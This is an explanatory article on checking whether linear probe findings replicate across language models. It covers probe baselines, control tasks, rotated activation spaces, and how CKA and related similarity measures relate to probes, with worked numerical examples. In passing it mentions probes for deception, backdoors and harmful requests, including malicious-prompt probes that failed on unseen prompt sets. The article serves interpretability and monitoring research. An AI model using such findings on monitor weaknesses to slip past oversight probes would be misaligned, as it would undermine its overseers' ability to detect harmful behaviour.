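# Replicating probing results across models with representation similarity measures such as CKA

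## Probes, activations and what it means for a result to replicate

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they contain information about some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. The technique began with image models. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the same idea to language models to classify statements as true or false. Researchers have since built probes for deception, harmful requests and hidden backdoors.

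Many of these results come from one model or a handful. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that language models represent truth along a single direction, but listed as a limitation that they had studied only the LLaMA-2 family. A general claim needs evidence from more models, and so does an auditor who wants to reuse a probe on a new model. Researchers can repeat the probing in other models, or compare the models' activations directly with a representation similarity measure such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score from 0 to 1. How much either method adds depends on what a probe score means.

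### From a sentence to a score

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the vector through a linear map and adds its result back in. The activation at layer 10 is this vector after ten layers have added to it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it produces 32 activations of 4,096 numbers each for every token.

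Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed the chat version of this model for truth. They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and recorded the activation at the closing full stop, where the model has the whole sentence to draw on. At each layer they then fitted a logistic regression:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

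Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, w is a list of 4,096 weights, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w so that true statements get high values and false ones get low values. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe scores a statement by how far its activation lies along that direction. A mean-shift probe sets w without fitting, as the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

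Poulis and colleagues trained the probe on 1,116 statements and scored it on the other 478. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,116 examples, even a random one, so only its performance on unseen statements counts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used a stricter test on probes for harmful requests. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt together with their harmless look-alikes, and chose the layer using only the remaining types so that searching over layers could not inflate the result.

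The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes well but ranks false statements above true ones.

### Why a high score is ambiguous

The truth probe reached an AUROC near 1 from layer 4 onwards. Poulis and colleagues then applied it to negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10 the AUROC was close to 0, as the probe classified true negations as false and false ones as true. In those layers, it had picked up a feature other than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as an example of a feature that can coincide with truth. Paris is closely associated with France, so a statement that links the two is true unless it is negated. From the middle layers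 on, a probe trained the same way handled negations well.

A good probe score can be misleading for two reasons. The probe may have learned the task from its labels, using the activations only to tell inputs apart. Or the activations may encode something that only correlates with the property in that dataset.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on what the probe itself learns. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a small neural network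 scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but showed a far greater capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. Considering selectivity can change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, at 26.0 against 31.4.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations carry no information about random labels. Activations do encode word identity, so success on random word tags may come partly from the activations and not only from the probe. When the labels apply to whole statements and each statement occurs only once, memorising shuffled labels doesn't help on held-out statements, so the control scores near chance almost by construction. A useful control has to imitate a shortcut that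 the probe could actually take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes whose labels depend partly on an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their success.

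*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, is too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. A probe that responds to a telltale word in the true class would also be highly selective.

When words in the text can give away the label, a probe needs a text-only baseline. This is a classifier that uses the same labels and data split but receives only the words, usually as weighted word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this classifier and a constant guess of the most common label. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds another baseline, a probe on the average input embedding before the network has processed anything.

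These baselines often account for much of a probe's performance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for emotions reached 63.6 percent accuracy, where chance was 10 percent. Training on shuffled labels gave 10.6 percent, close to chance, but word counts alone gave 54.6 percent, more than four fifths of the probe's gain over chance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a text-only AUROC of up to 0.97 for flattering responses from Google's Gemma-3-12B, with the activation probe ahead by only 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead was 0.03 to 0.08. Comparing only the two models' raw probe scores would hide this difference.

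The choice of test set matters as much. Tsatsos used prompts in which alarming words occur in both classes, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes beat the text baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on these prompts and by 0.03 to 0.20 on an independent set.

Counting words can't detect some correlates of truth because the model computes them itself. Marks and Tegmark worried that their probes might be detecting probability, since models tend to assign higher probability to true statements. Across their city statements, the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.85. In the negated versions it was −0.63, since "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. Those probes did worse than chance on some datasets where probability and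 truth are negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have found more than plausibility.

### Why two models' activations do not line up

Even if the truth probe passes all these checks in one model, its weights usually can't be applied to a second model, because the two models' activations have different widths. The four models that Poulis and colleagues studied have widths of 2,304, 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096. A probe with 4,096 weights can't be applied to a model with only 2,304 numbers per token.

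Equal widths do not solve the problem, because the coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The probe w = (1, 0) separates them perfectly. Rotating the space by 90 degrees moves true statements to (0, 1) and false ones to (0, −1). The old probe now gives every statement a score of 0, but no information has been lost, since the probe (0, 1) separates them perfectly.

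Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this kind of rotation on a real transformer. They applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from the residual stream and the reverse rotation to every matrix that writes to it, and the model's loss barely changed. They also found that training favours some coordinates, which take unusually large values, and they suspect that the training algorithm, Adam, is the cause. This favouring within one model gives no reason to expect coordinate 512 to mean the same thing in another model.

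Separately trained models seem to learn representations that are rotated relative to each other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, trained with different random seeds. The rotations that best map one copy onto another look like random draws. A dictionary of features learned on one copy was useless on another, but once McCann fitted a single rotation between the two, it worked nearly as well as on the original copy. It is not yet known whether this holds for models a hundred times larger.

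Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models of equal width give identical output scores on every input, then under mild conditions their last-layer activations differ by an invertible affine map, meaning a combination of turning, stretching and shifting that can be undone. A probe on one model therefore has a counterpart on the other with different weights but the same scores. Probe scores can be compared directly across models, but comparing weights is meaningless until the two coordinate systems have been related. Models trained further from a common base are an exception because they inherit its coordinates, and Tsatsos could apply base-model probes to them unchanged.

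Matching layers across models is also difficult. Layer 12 is 46 percent of the way through the 26-layer Gemma-2-2b but 29 percent of the way through the 42-layer Gemma-2-9b. Researchers often compare layers at equal relative depth, as *Represented but misread* does at two thirds of each network, but models may not reach the same stage of processing at the same relative depth. A mismatch could be serious for the truth probe because it behaves so differently in early and middle layers.

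### Four senses of replication

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would make a mechanism in one model "the same" as a mechanism in another, and separates function from position, among other criteria. In Pythia models trained from different seeds, Trott found that attention heads attending to the previous token emerged at very similar points in training, but their positions in the network were much less consistent. "The probe replicates" can likewise mean at least four different things.

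In the weakest sense of replication, a new probe also succeeds on a second model. Researchers run the same statements through the second model, train a new probe on its activations and compare held-out scores. Success in this retrained-probe replication means that a linear classifier can recover the labels in both models, so the finding isn't specific to one network. It doesn't rule out a flaw in the dataset, because every model is tested on the same data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes for malicious prompts in seven models from three families and got 98.8 to 100 percent accuracy in all of them. Simple word-count classifiers mostly exceeded 95 percent on the same kind of data. On two unseen collections of harmful prompts, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0 and 43 percent in all seven models, so the result that replicated was largely a sensitivity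 to phrasing and trigger words.

Fragility can also replicate across models. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied ten models from four families and found that true and false statements became harder to separate as typos, negation or translation made the text less like the model's training data. A replication therefore needs the hard test sets as well as the easy one. This matters even more if success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests it might.

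A stronger claim is that the fresh probe also succeeds at a corresponding depth. This would suggest that both models make the property available at a similar stage of processing, though it would not show that they arrange it in the same way. The best layer is also an unreliable basis for comparison. In Tsatsos's Llama model, it varied between layers 12 and 23 depending on which prompts were in the training set. Two models may therefore share a best layer by chance, and a modest gap between their best layers may mean little. Comparing full curves of probe score against depth gives better evidence than comparing only their peaks.

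Transferring a frozen probe is a stricter test than training a fresh one on the second model. Researchers relate the two activation spaces, ideally with unlabelled inputs, and then apply the first model's probe without retraining it. Success means that the second model separates true from false along the counterpart of the original direction. A fresh probe can't show this, because it can use any direction that works. A probe that detects a shared correlate of truth would also transfer, so the text-only baseline is still necessary. Failure is harder to interpret. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the target model does well. The models may arrange the property differently, or the method of relating them may have lost the relevant direction.

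All three claims concern what an outside classifier can extract, not whether the model itself uses the direction. A further claim, the strongest, is that the direction plays the same causal role in both models. Marks and Tegmark tested for a causal role by adding the truth direction to a model's activations on false statements and checking whether the model then labeled them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a logistic-regression direction trained on city statements scored 0.13 and the mean-shift direction scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well.

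Even a large effect doesn't establish what the direction represents. The mean-shift direction from the likely-or-unlikely text scored 0.70 in the same test, on statements where probability and truth correlate at 0.95. Replicating the intervention in a second model would show that both models' answers depend on such a direction. Determining whether it tracks truth or probability would require test statements where the two are not strongly correlated.

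The order from weak to strong is only rough. Two models could each use a truth direction that a newly trained probe finds, even if no probe trained on one model works unchanged on the other. Similarity measures are relevant to the middle of the range, where researchers have to decide which layers correspond and whether two activation spaces are similar enough for a probe to transfer. CKA compares the two models' activations for the same sentences without using truth labels, so a high score can come from features of those sentences unrelated to truth.

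## How CKA and other similarity measures work

Two models' activations have no shared coordinate system, but researchers can run the same inputs through both models and check whether inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. Neuroscientists were already comparing brain regions this way when *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA as a measure for neural networks.

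### Computing CKA

The linear version of CKA takes four steps.

1. Run the same n inputs through both models and record one activation per input at the chosen layers. This gives a table X for the first model, with n rows and one column per coordinate, and a table Y for the second.
2. Centre both tables by subtracting from each column its average over the inputs.
3. Within each model, take the inner product of every pair of activations by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. It is positive when two activations deviate from the average in similar directions and negative when they deviate in opposite ones. These products fill two tables with n rows and n columns, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
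4. Multiply each entry of K by the entry of L in the same position, add up the products and divide by the size of each table:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other and 0 when no coordinate of one model correlates with any coordinate of the other.

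The activations being compared can have different widths. Suppose one model has 4,096 numbers per activation and another has 2,304, and a researcher runs the 1,594 city statements from the truth-probe experiment through both. X and Y have different numbers of columns, but K and L are both 1,594 by 1,594. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses this property to compare eleven sites within every layer, even where their widths differ.

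Researchers can also compute the score without forming K and L. The sum in step 4 equals the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, which holds the inner product of every column of X with every column of Y. This gives a more compact formula:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The symbol ‖·‖_F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The compact form is quicker than the n-by-n form when there are more inputs than coordinates, and slower when there are fewer.

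A more general form allows other ways of scoring how alike two inputs are. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centring matrix. When the entries of K and L are inner products, the formula gives linear CKA again. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which falls towards zero as two activations move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, so with a small σ, only close neighbours affect the score.

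### An example with three inputs

Model A is an invented model with two numbers per activation. The table below gives centred activations for three inputs in model A and in three altered copies of it. The lower rows give the inner products.

| | Model A | A turned by 90° and tripled | A turned, tripled and spread over three numbers | A with its second number tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 6) | (2, 4, 4) | (2, 0) |
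| Input 2 | (−1, 1) | (−3, −3) | (1, −1, −4) | (−1, 3) |
| Input 3 | (−1, −1) | (3, −3) | (−3, −3, 0) | (−1, −3) |
| 1 with 1 | 4 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 1 with 2 | −2 | −18 | −18 | −2 |
| 1 with 3 | −2 | −18 | −18 | −2 |
| 2 with 2 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 with 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 3 with 3 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| CKA with A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Rotating the activations changes every coordinate but preserves lengths and angles, so the inner products stay the same. Tripling the activations multiplies every inner product by nine, but the division in step 4 cancels this factor, so CKA stays at 1. CKA is also 1 for the copy with three numbers per activation, even though its coordinates look very different from A's.

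Tripling only the second number, by contrast, lowers CKA. The inner product of inputs 2 and 3 changes from 0 to −8. The summed products of the two tables come to 72 and the product of their sizes is 120, so CKA falls to 72/120 = 0.6. No information has been lost, since a probe on A gives the same scores as before if its weight on the second number is divided by three.

Kornblith and colleagues explain this sensitivity by rewriting linear CKA in terms of principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary most:

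CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ lists the inputs' positions along the first model's i-th component, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is the variation along it. vⱼ and μⱼ are their counterparts in the second model. Agreement between two components counts in proportion to the variation along both. In model A, the first number accounts for 6 of the 8 units of squared variation. In the stretched copy, the second number accounts for 18 of 24. Both models contain the same two directions, but the main direction in one is the minor direction in the other.

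### Why CKA does not ignore stretching

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should react to stretching. Kornblith and colleagues report an argument by Raghu and colleagues that it should not. The next layer of a network first multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If an invertible matrix A turns X into XA, replacing W with A⁻¹W keeps the network's output the same, so X and XA could count as equivalent.

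Kornblith and colleagues object that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps stops being informative when a model has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. For example, two models of width 4,096 produce activation tables X and Y with one row for each of the 1,594 city statements. Unless some statement's activation is a weighted sum of the others, all 1,594 rows in each table are independent. Adding more independent rows can then extend X and Y to square, invertible tables X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ turns X exactly into Y, so the measure must give X and Y the same score against any third set of activations, whatever the two models have learned.

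Probes have the same problem, so researchers score them on unseen statements, but they compute the standard similarity measures on all the inputs at once. The problem is less serious when inputs far outnumber coordinates, which can happen when every token in a large text collection counts as an input. But probing datasets often have only one or two thousand statements.

Another objection to measures that ignore stretching is that stretching a direction changes what a network learns. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, makes the fastest progress along directions of large variation. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores stretching would score two networks that agree only in their largest components the same as two that agree only in their smallest.

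If the random starting weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training on the originals. Kornblith and colleagues therefore want a similarity measure to ignore rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but no broader class of transformations. A measure that also ignored separate rescaling of each coordinate would ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of each coordinate and another rotation.

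This argument applies better to how networks learn than to what a probe can read. Two models related by the kind of affine map in Lee and Kondor's theorem could have a CKA well below 1, even though each probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other.

### Other measures and what they ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has the broad invariance that Kornblith and colleagues reject. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. CCA finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the correlations ρᵢ, or of their squares. Stretching a coordinate doesn't change the score, because the fitted weights offset it. For the three inputs above, CCA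 gives 1 for A and its stretched copy. It also gives 1 for any other two models with two numbers per activation, unless one of them places all three inputs on a line.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) is one of two variants that try to stop minor directions from counting as much as major ones. It discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to account for 99 percent of the variance, and applies CCA to the rest. As Kornblith and colleagues note, SVCCA is invariant to affine transformations only if the same components are kept, and stretching a discarded direction far enough causes it to be included. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate the property when they call SVCCA invariant to affine transformations without this condition.

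Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but replaces the plain average with Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute inner products between the i-th weighted sum and each column of X. Swapping the two models can therefore change the score, and so can rotating X, because rotation changes the columns. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a different formula under the same name, following code from the measure's inventors. Their weight is the sum of the absolute values of the i-th weighted sum's entries, which rotating X does not change.

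Orthogonal Procrustes distance is more direct. It finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's, and measures the distance that remains:

min ‖X − YQ‖_F = √(‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*)

The nuclear norm ‖XᵀY‖_* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly matched directions in the two models vary together. The numerator of CKA sums the squares of these values, so strong shared directions dominate CKA more than they dominate Procrustes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses the squared Procrustes distance.

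Procrustes distance depends on scale. It is about 5.7 between model A and its turned and tripled copy, and it drops to 0 only after both tables are scaled to the same size. To find Q for models of different widths, researchers can add columns of zeros to the narrower table. Unlike CKA, the method gives an explicit map between the two models, which researchers could use to transfer a probe from one to the other.

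Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers compute a dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each of two models, then correlate the two lists of dissimilarities, often by rank. The choice of dissimilarity determines which transformations of the activations leave the result unchanged. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance, but it does affect the measure used in the original version, the correlation between two activations' coordinates, because that correlation depends on each activation's average over its own coordinates.

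*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show how much these choices can change the result. One system devotes 99 percent of its neurons to signal A and 1 percent to signal B, and another does the reverse. Linear regression from one to the other rates them as identical because each contains both signals, while RSA rates them as very dissimilar. Both results are valid, but regression is the relevant measure for judging whether a probe for signal B could work in both systems, and RSA is the relevant one for comparing what dominates each system's activity.

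Mutual k-nearest neighbours uses only the ranking of distances around each input. It finds the k inputs closest to input i in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

In model A, input 2 lies closest to input 3, at a distance of 2. In the stretched copy, input 3 is 6 away from input 2, and input 1 is closer, at 4.2. Stretching can therefore lower this score too. Rearranging distant groups of inputs doesn't change the score as long as each input keeps the same nearest neighbours, so a high score is weak evidence that the overall layouts match.

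The following table, based on work by Klabunde and colleagues and by Kornblith and colleagues, shows which changes to one model's activations leave each similarity score unchanged.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Adding the same vector to every activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| CKA with RBF kernel | Unchanged | Unchanged if σ scales with the distances | Changes | Unchanged |
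| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the same components survive | Unchanged |
| PWCCA, column-based weights | Changes | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Unchanged | Unchanged only after scaling to equal size | Changes | Unchanged only after centring |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and rank correlation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
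| Mutual k-nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |

Lu and colleagues suggest CKA for comparisons across architectures, CCA for closely related models and neighbour-based measures for local structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend computing several measures where possible and checking whether the conclusion holds across them. This is safer for probing, because none of these measures targets the property a probe is meant to detect. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses linear CKA throughout, warns that the score does not identify which features two models share.

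### What to report with a score

A complete CKA result includes the score and every detail of the computation that can affect it. For example, a score of 0.8 might be reported as the debiased linear CKA between the residual streams after layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of Gemma-2-2b, on 1,594 city statements, at the final full stop, with centred columns and no other normalisation.

A similarity score compares two models on a particular set of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues cite a finding by Brown and colleagues that using inputs from a different distribution significantly changed both CKA and Procrustes scores. The inputs used to test a claim about truth should therefore include the kinds of statement the claim covers, including negations. The number of inputs also matters, because ordinary CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs relative to the width of the representations.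 *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) repeats each comparison on three random subsamples and averages the results. Reporting the spread as well would show how much a score depends on the sample.

Researchers who report a similarity score should give both the layer number and the place within the layer where they took the activations, since a transformer layer has several such places. For example, the output of the attention step is a different vector from the residual stream after the layer. Researchers who search many pairs of layers and report only the best score should also say how many pairs they searched.

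Centring moves all activations by the same amount, so it preserves the distances between them but changes their angles from the origin. Scaling every activation to length 1 preserves the angles but changes the distances. Klabunde and colleagues advise caution with both kinds of normalisation, because each is appropriate only if the difference it removes is unimportant.

**Kernel and estimator.** Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code behind five papers and needed twelve names to distinguish the versions of CKA they found. The versions differed in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC and the final scoring, with some reporting an angle and others its cosine. They ran these versions on 100 pairs of artificial datasets, each with 40 examples and 20 features, adding different amounts of noise to one member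 of each pair. Different versions gave widely different scores for the same pair, and no simple conversion turned one version's scores into another's. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, but this may not hold elsewhere. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a good example by stating its kernel, its token position and its rule for setting the kernel width σ, which is based on the median squared distance between activations.

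The estimator is the easiest of these to overlook. The HSIC formula given earlier includes each input's similarity to itself, which is large in any model and inflates the score. Debiased CKA replaces it, in both the top and the bottom line, with an estimator by Song and colleagues:

HSIC_u(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

K̃ and L̃ are the kernel tables with zeros on the diagonal, and 1 is a column of ones. The result can be slightly negative for unrelated activations. The formula needs at least four inputs, so it would not work for the three-input example.

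### Token positions and different tokenizers

Row i of X and row i of Y must describe the same input. This is simple when two models share a tokenizer, because each token can have its own row. *Unraveling Syntax* does this for models trained from different random seeds. But models from different families often split text differently. If a statement is nine tokens long in one model and eleven in another, the seventh token in one has no reliable counterpart in the other.

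The usual solution is to reduce each text to a single vector per model. One option is to use the activation at the last token, as in the truth-probe experiment. *TokDrift* (2025) does this to compare a model's activations before and after small rewrites that change how a piece of code splits into tokens. Another option is mean pooling, which averages the activations over all tokens. *DEPART* (2026) uses mean pooling to compare English sentences with their translations, arguing that last-token activations are unstable for short sentences. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) tests different ways of pooling the activations for captions by checking which one places captions close together when their images are similar.

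*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that mean pooling, which averages activations over all tokens, gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, even random ones. A single token near the start of the text had such a large activation that it dominated the average. The study solved the problem by excluding special tokens and the first position.

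Averaging over tokens divides the contribution of an oversized first-token vector by the number of tokens, so the contribution is larger in short texts than in long ones. CKA's centring step doesn't remove this difference, because it removes only what is the same for every text. If both models have an oversized first-token vector, a high CKA could come mostly from both receiving the same mixture of short and long texts.

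For a probing claim, the best token position for computing CKA is the one the probe uses. If a truth probe uses activations at the final full stop, CKA on activations averaged across tokens compares vectors the probe never uses. The full stop also suits comparisons between model families, provided both tokenizers keep it as a separate token.

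## What the mathematics says about similarity scores and probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proved that CKA is closely linked to probing, even though it uses no labels. Linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two models agree, averaged over random labellings of the inputs. A probing claim concerns only one labelling, which may contribute very little to that average.

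### CKA as an average over probes

Take n inputs with centred activation tables X and Y, and a list t of labels, +1 for true and −1 for false. A linear readout with weights w gives the inputs the scores Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the w that maximises

(1/n) tᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term is large when the scores match the labels. The second is a penalty, set by the matrix G, that stops the weights from growing without limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

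w* = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀt

The simplest choice is G = bI, which penalises only the size of the weights. Then w* is Xᵀt/(nb), the summed activations of the true inputs minus those of the false ones, divided by a constant. Since the activations are centred, w* points in the same direction as the difference between the two class averages, so the readout behind CKA is the mean-shift probe.

Its scores are Xw* = XXᵀt/(nb) = Kt/(nb), where K is the table of inner products used to compute CKA. The best readout of the second model gives Lt/(nb). The agreement between the two is their inner product:

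agreement = tᵀKLt / (nb)² = Σᵢⱼ (KL)ᵢⱼ tᵢtⱼ / (nb)²

Now suppose a fair coin decides the label of each input. The product tᵢtⱼ is always 1 when i and j are the same input and averages 0 when they are different, so only the diagonal terms remain:

average agreement = Σᵢ (KL)ᵢᵢ / (nb)² = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (nb)²

This is the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two models' average agreements with themselves cancels the constants and gives CKA exactly. This holds for any labels that have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs.

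Coin-toss labels are more like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks than like truth labels. Truth is one of 2¹⁵⁹⁴ possible labellings of the 1,594 city statements. Harvey and colleagues also give the average for other sets of tasks, which is tr(KCL) up to a constant, where C is the average of ttᵀ over the label vectors t. CKA sets C to the identity matrix, but a claim about truth needs C = ttᵀ, where t is the vector of truth labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest this fixed-label version for comparisons that test a specific hypothesis.

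The average also gives tasks unequal weight. Labels that follow a high-variance direction produce large scores Kt, so agreement on them counts for more.

### Two properties and three models

Suppose four statements differ in topic (geography or history) and in truth. Model X encodes both properties, but topic has three times the amplitude of truth. Model Y encodes only topic. Model Z encodes both, with the amplitudes reversed.

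| Statement | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Geography, true | (3, 1) | 3 | (1, 3) |
| 2. Geography, false | (3, −1) | 3 | (1, −3) |
| 3. History, true | (−3, 1) | −3 | (−1, 3) |
| 4. History, false | (−3, −1) | −3 | (−1, −3) |

The inner products of statement 1 with statements 1 to 4 are 10, 8, −8 and −10 in model X. They are 9, 9, −9 and −9 in model Y, and 10, −8, 8 and −10 in model Z. The other rows of each table contain the same numbers in a different order and contribute equally, so one row is enough to compute CKA:

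CKA(X, Y) = (90 + 72 + 72 + 90) / √(328 · 324) = 324 / 326.0 = 0.994

CKA(X, Z) = (100 − 64 − 64 + 100) / √(328 · 328) = 72 / 328 = 0.22

A truth probe with weights (0, 1) works perfectly on model X. No probe of any kind can work on model Y, because statements 1 and 2 have the same activation there, yet X and Y have a CKA of 0.994. The probe from X also works perfectly on model Z, whose CKA with X is only 0.22.

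The decoding result explains both scores. With four statements, the average over coin-toss labels equals the average over four tasks: topic, truth, whether the statement is either true geography or false history, and a constant label. In each model, multiplying any one task's labels by the table of inner products only scales them by a single number.

| Task | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
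| Topic | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| Truth | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| True geography or false history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CKA is the cosine between two columns of this table. For X and Y it is (36 · 36 + 4 · 0) / (√(36² + 4²) · 36), again 0.994. The agreement comes entirely from topic, and the absence of truth from Y lowers the score by only 0.006. For X and Z, the readouts rank the statements identically on both tasks, but each task has a large value in one model and a small value in the other.

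In general, if a second model copies the first but deletes one principal component with variance λₖ, their CKA is √(1 − λₖ² / Σᵢλᵢ²). Deleting a component with a tenth of the variance of the largest one cannot lower CKA by more than about 0.005, even if that component carries all the information about truth. CKA can also understate similarity by just as much. If the amplitudes in models X and Z are s and 1 instead of 3 and 1, their CKA is 2s² / (s⁴ + 1), which is 0.02 at s = 10 and approaches zero as s grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of models that compute the same function and satisfy the paper's condition for exact "weak alignment".

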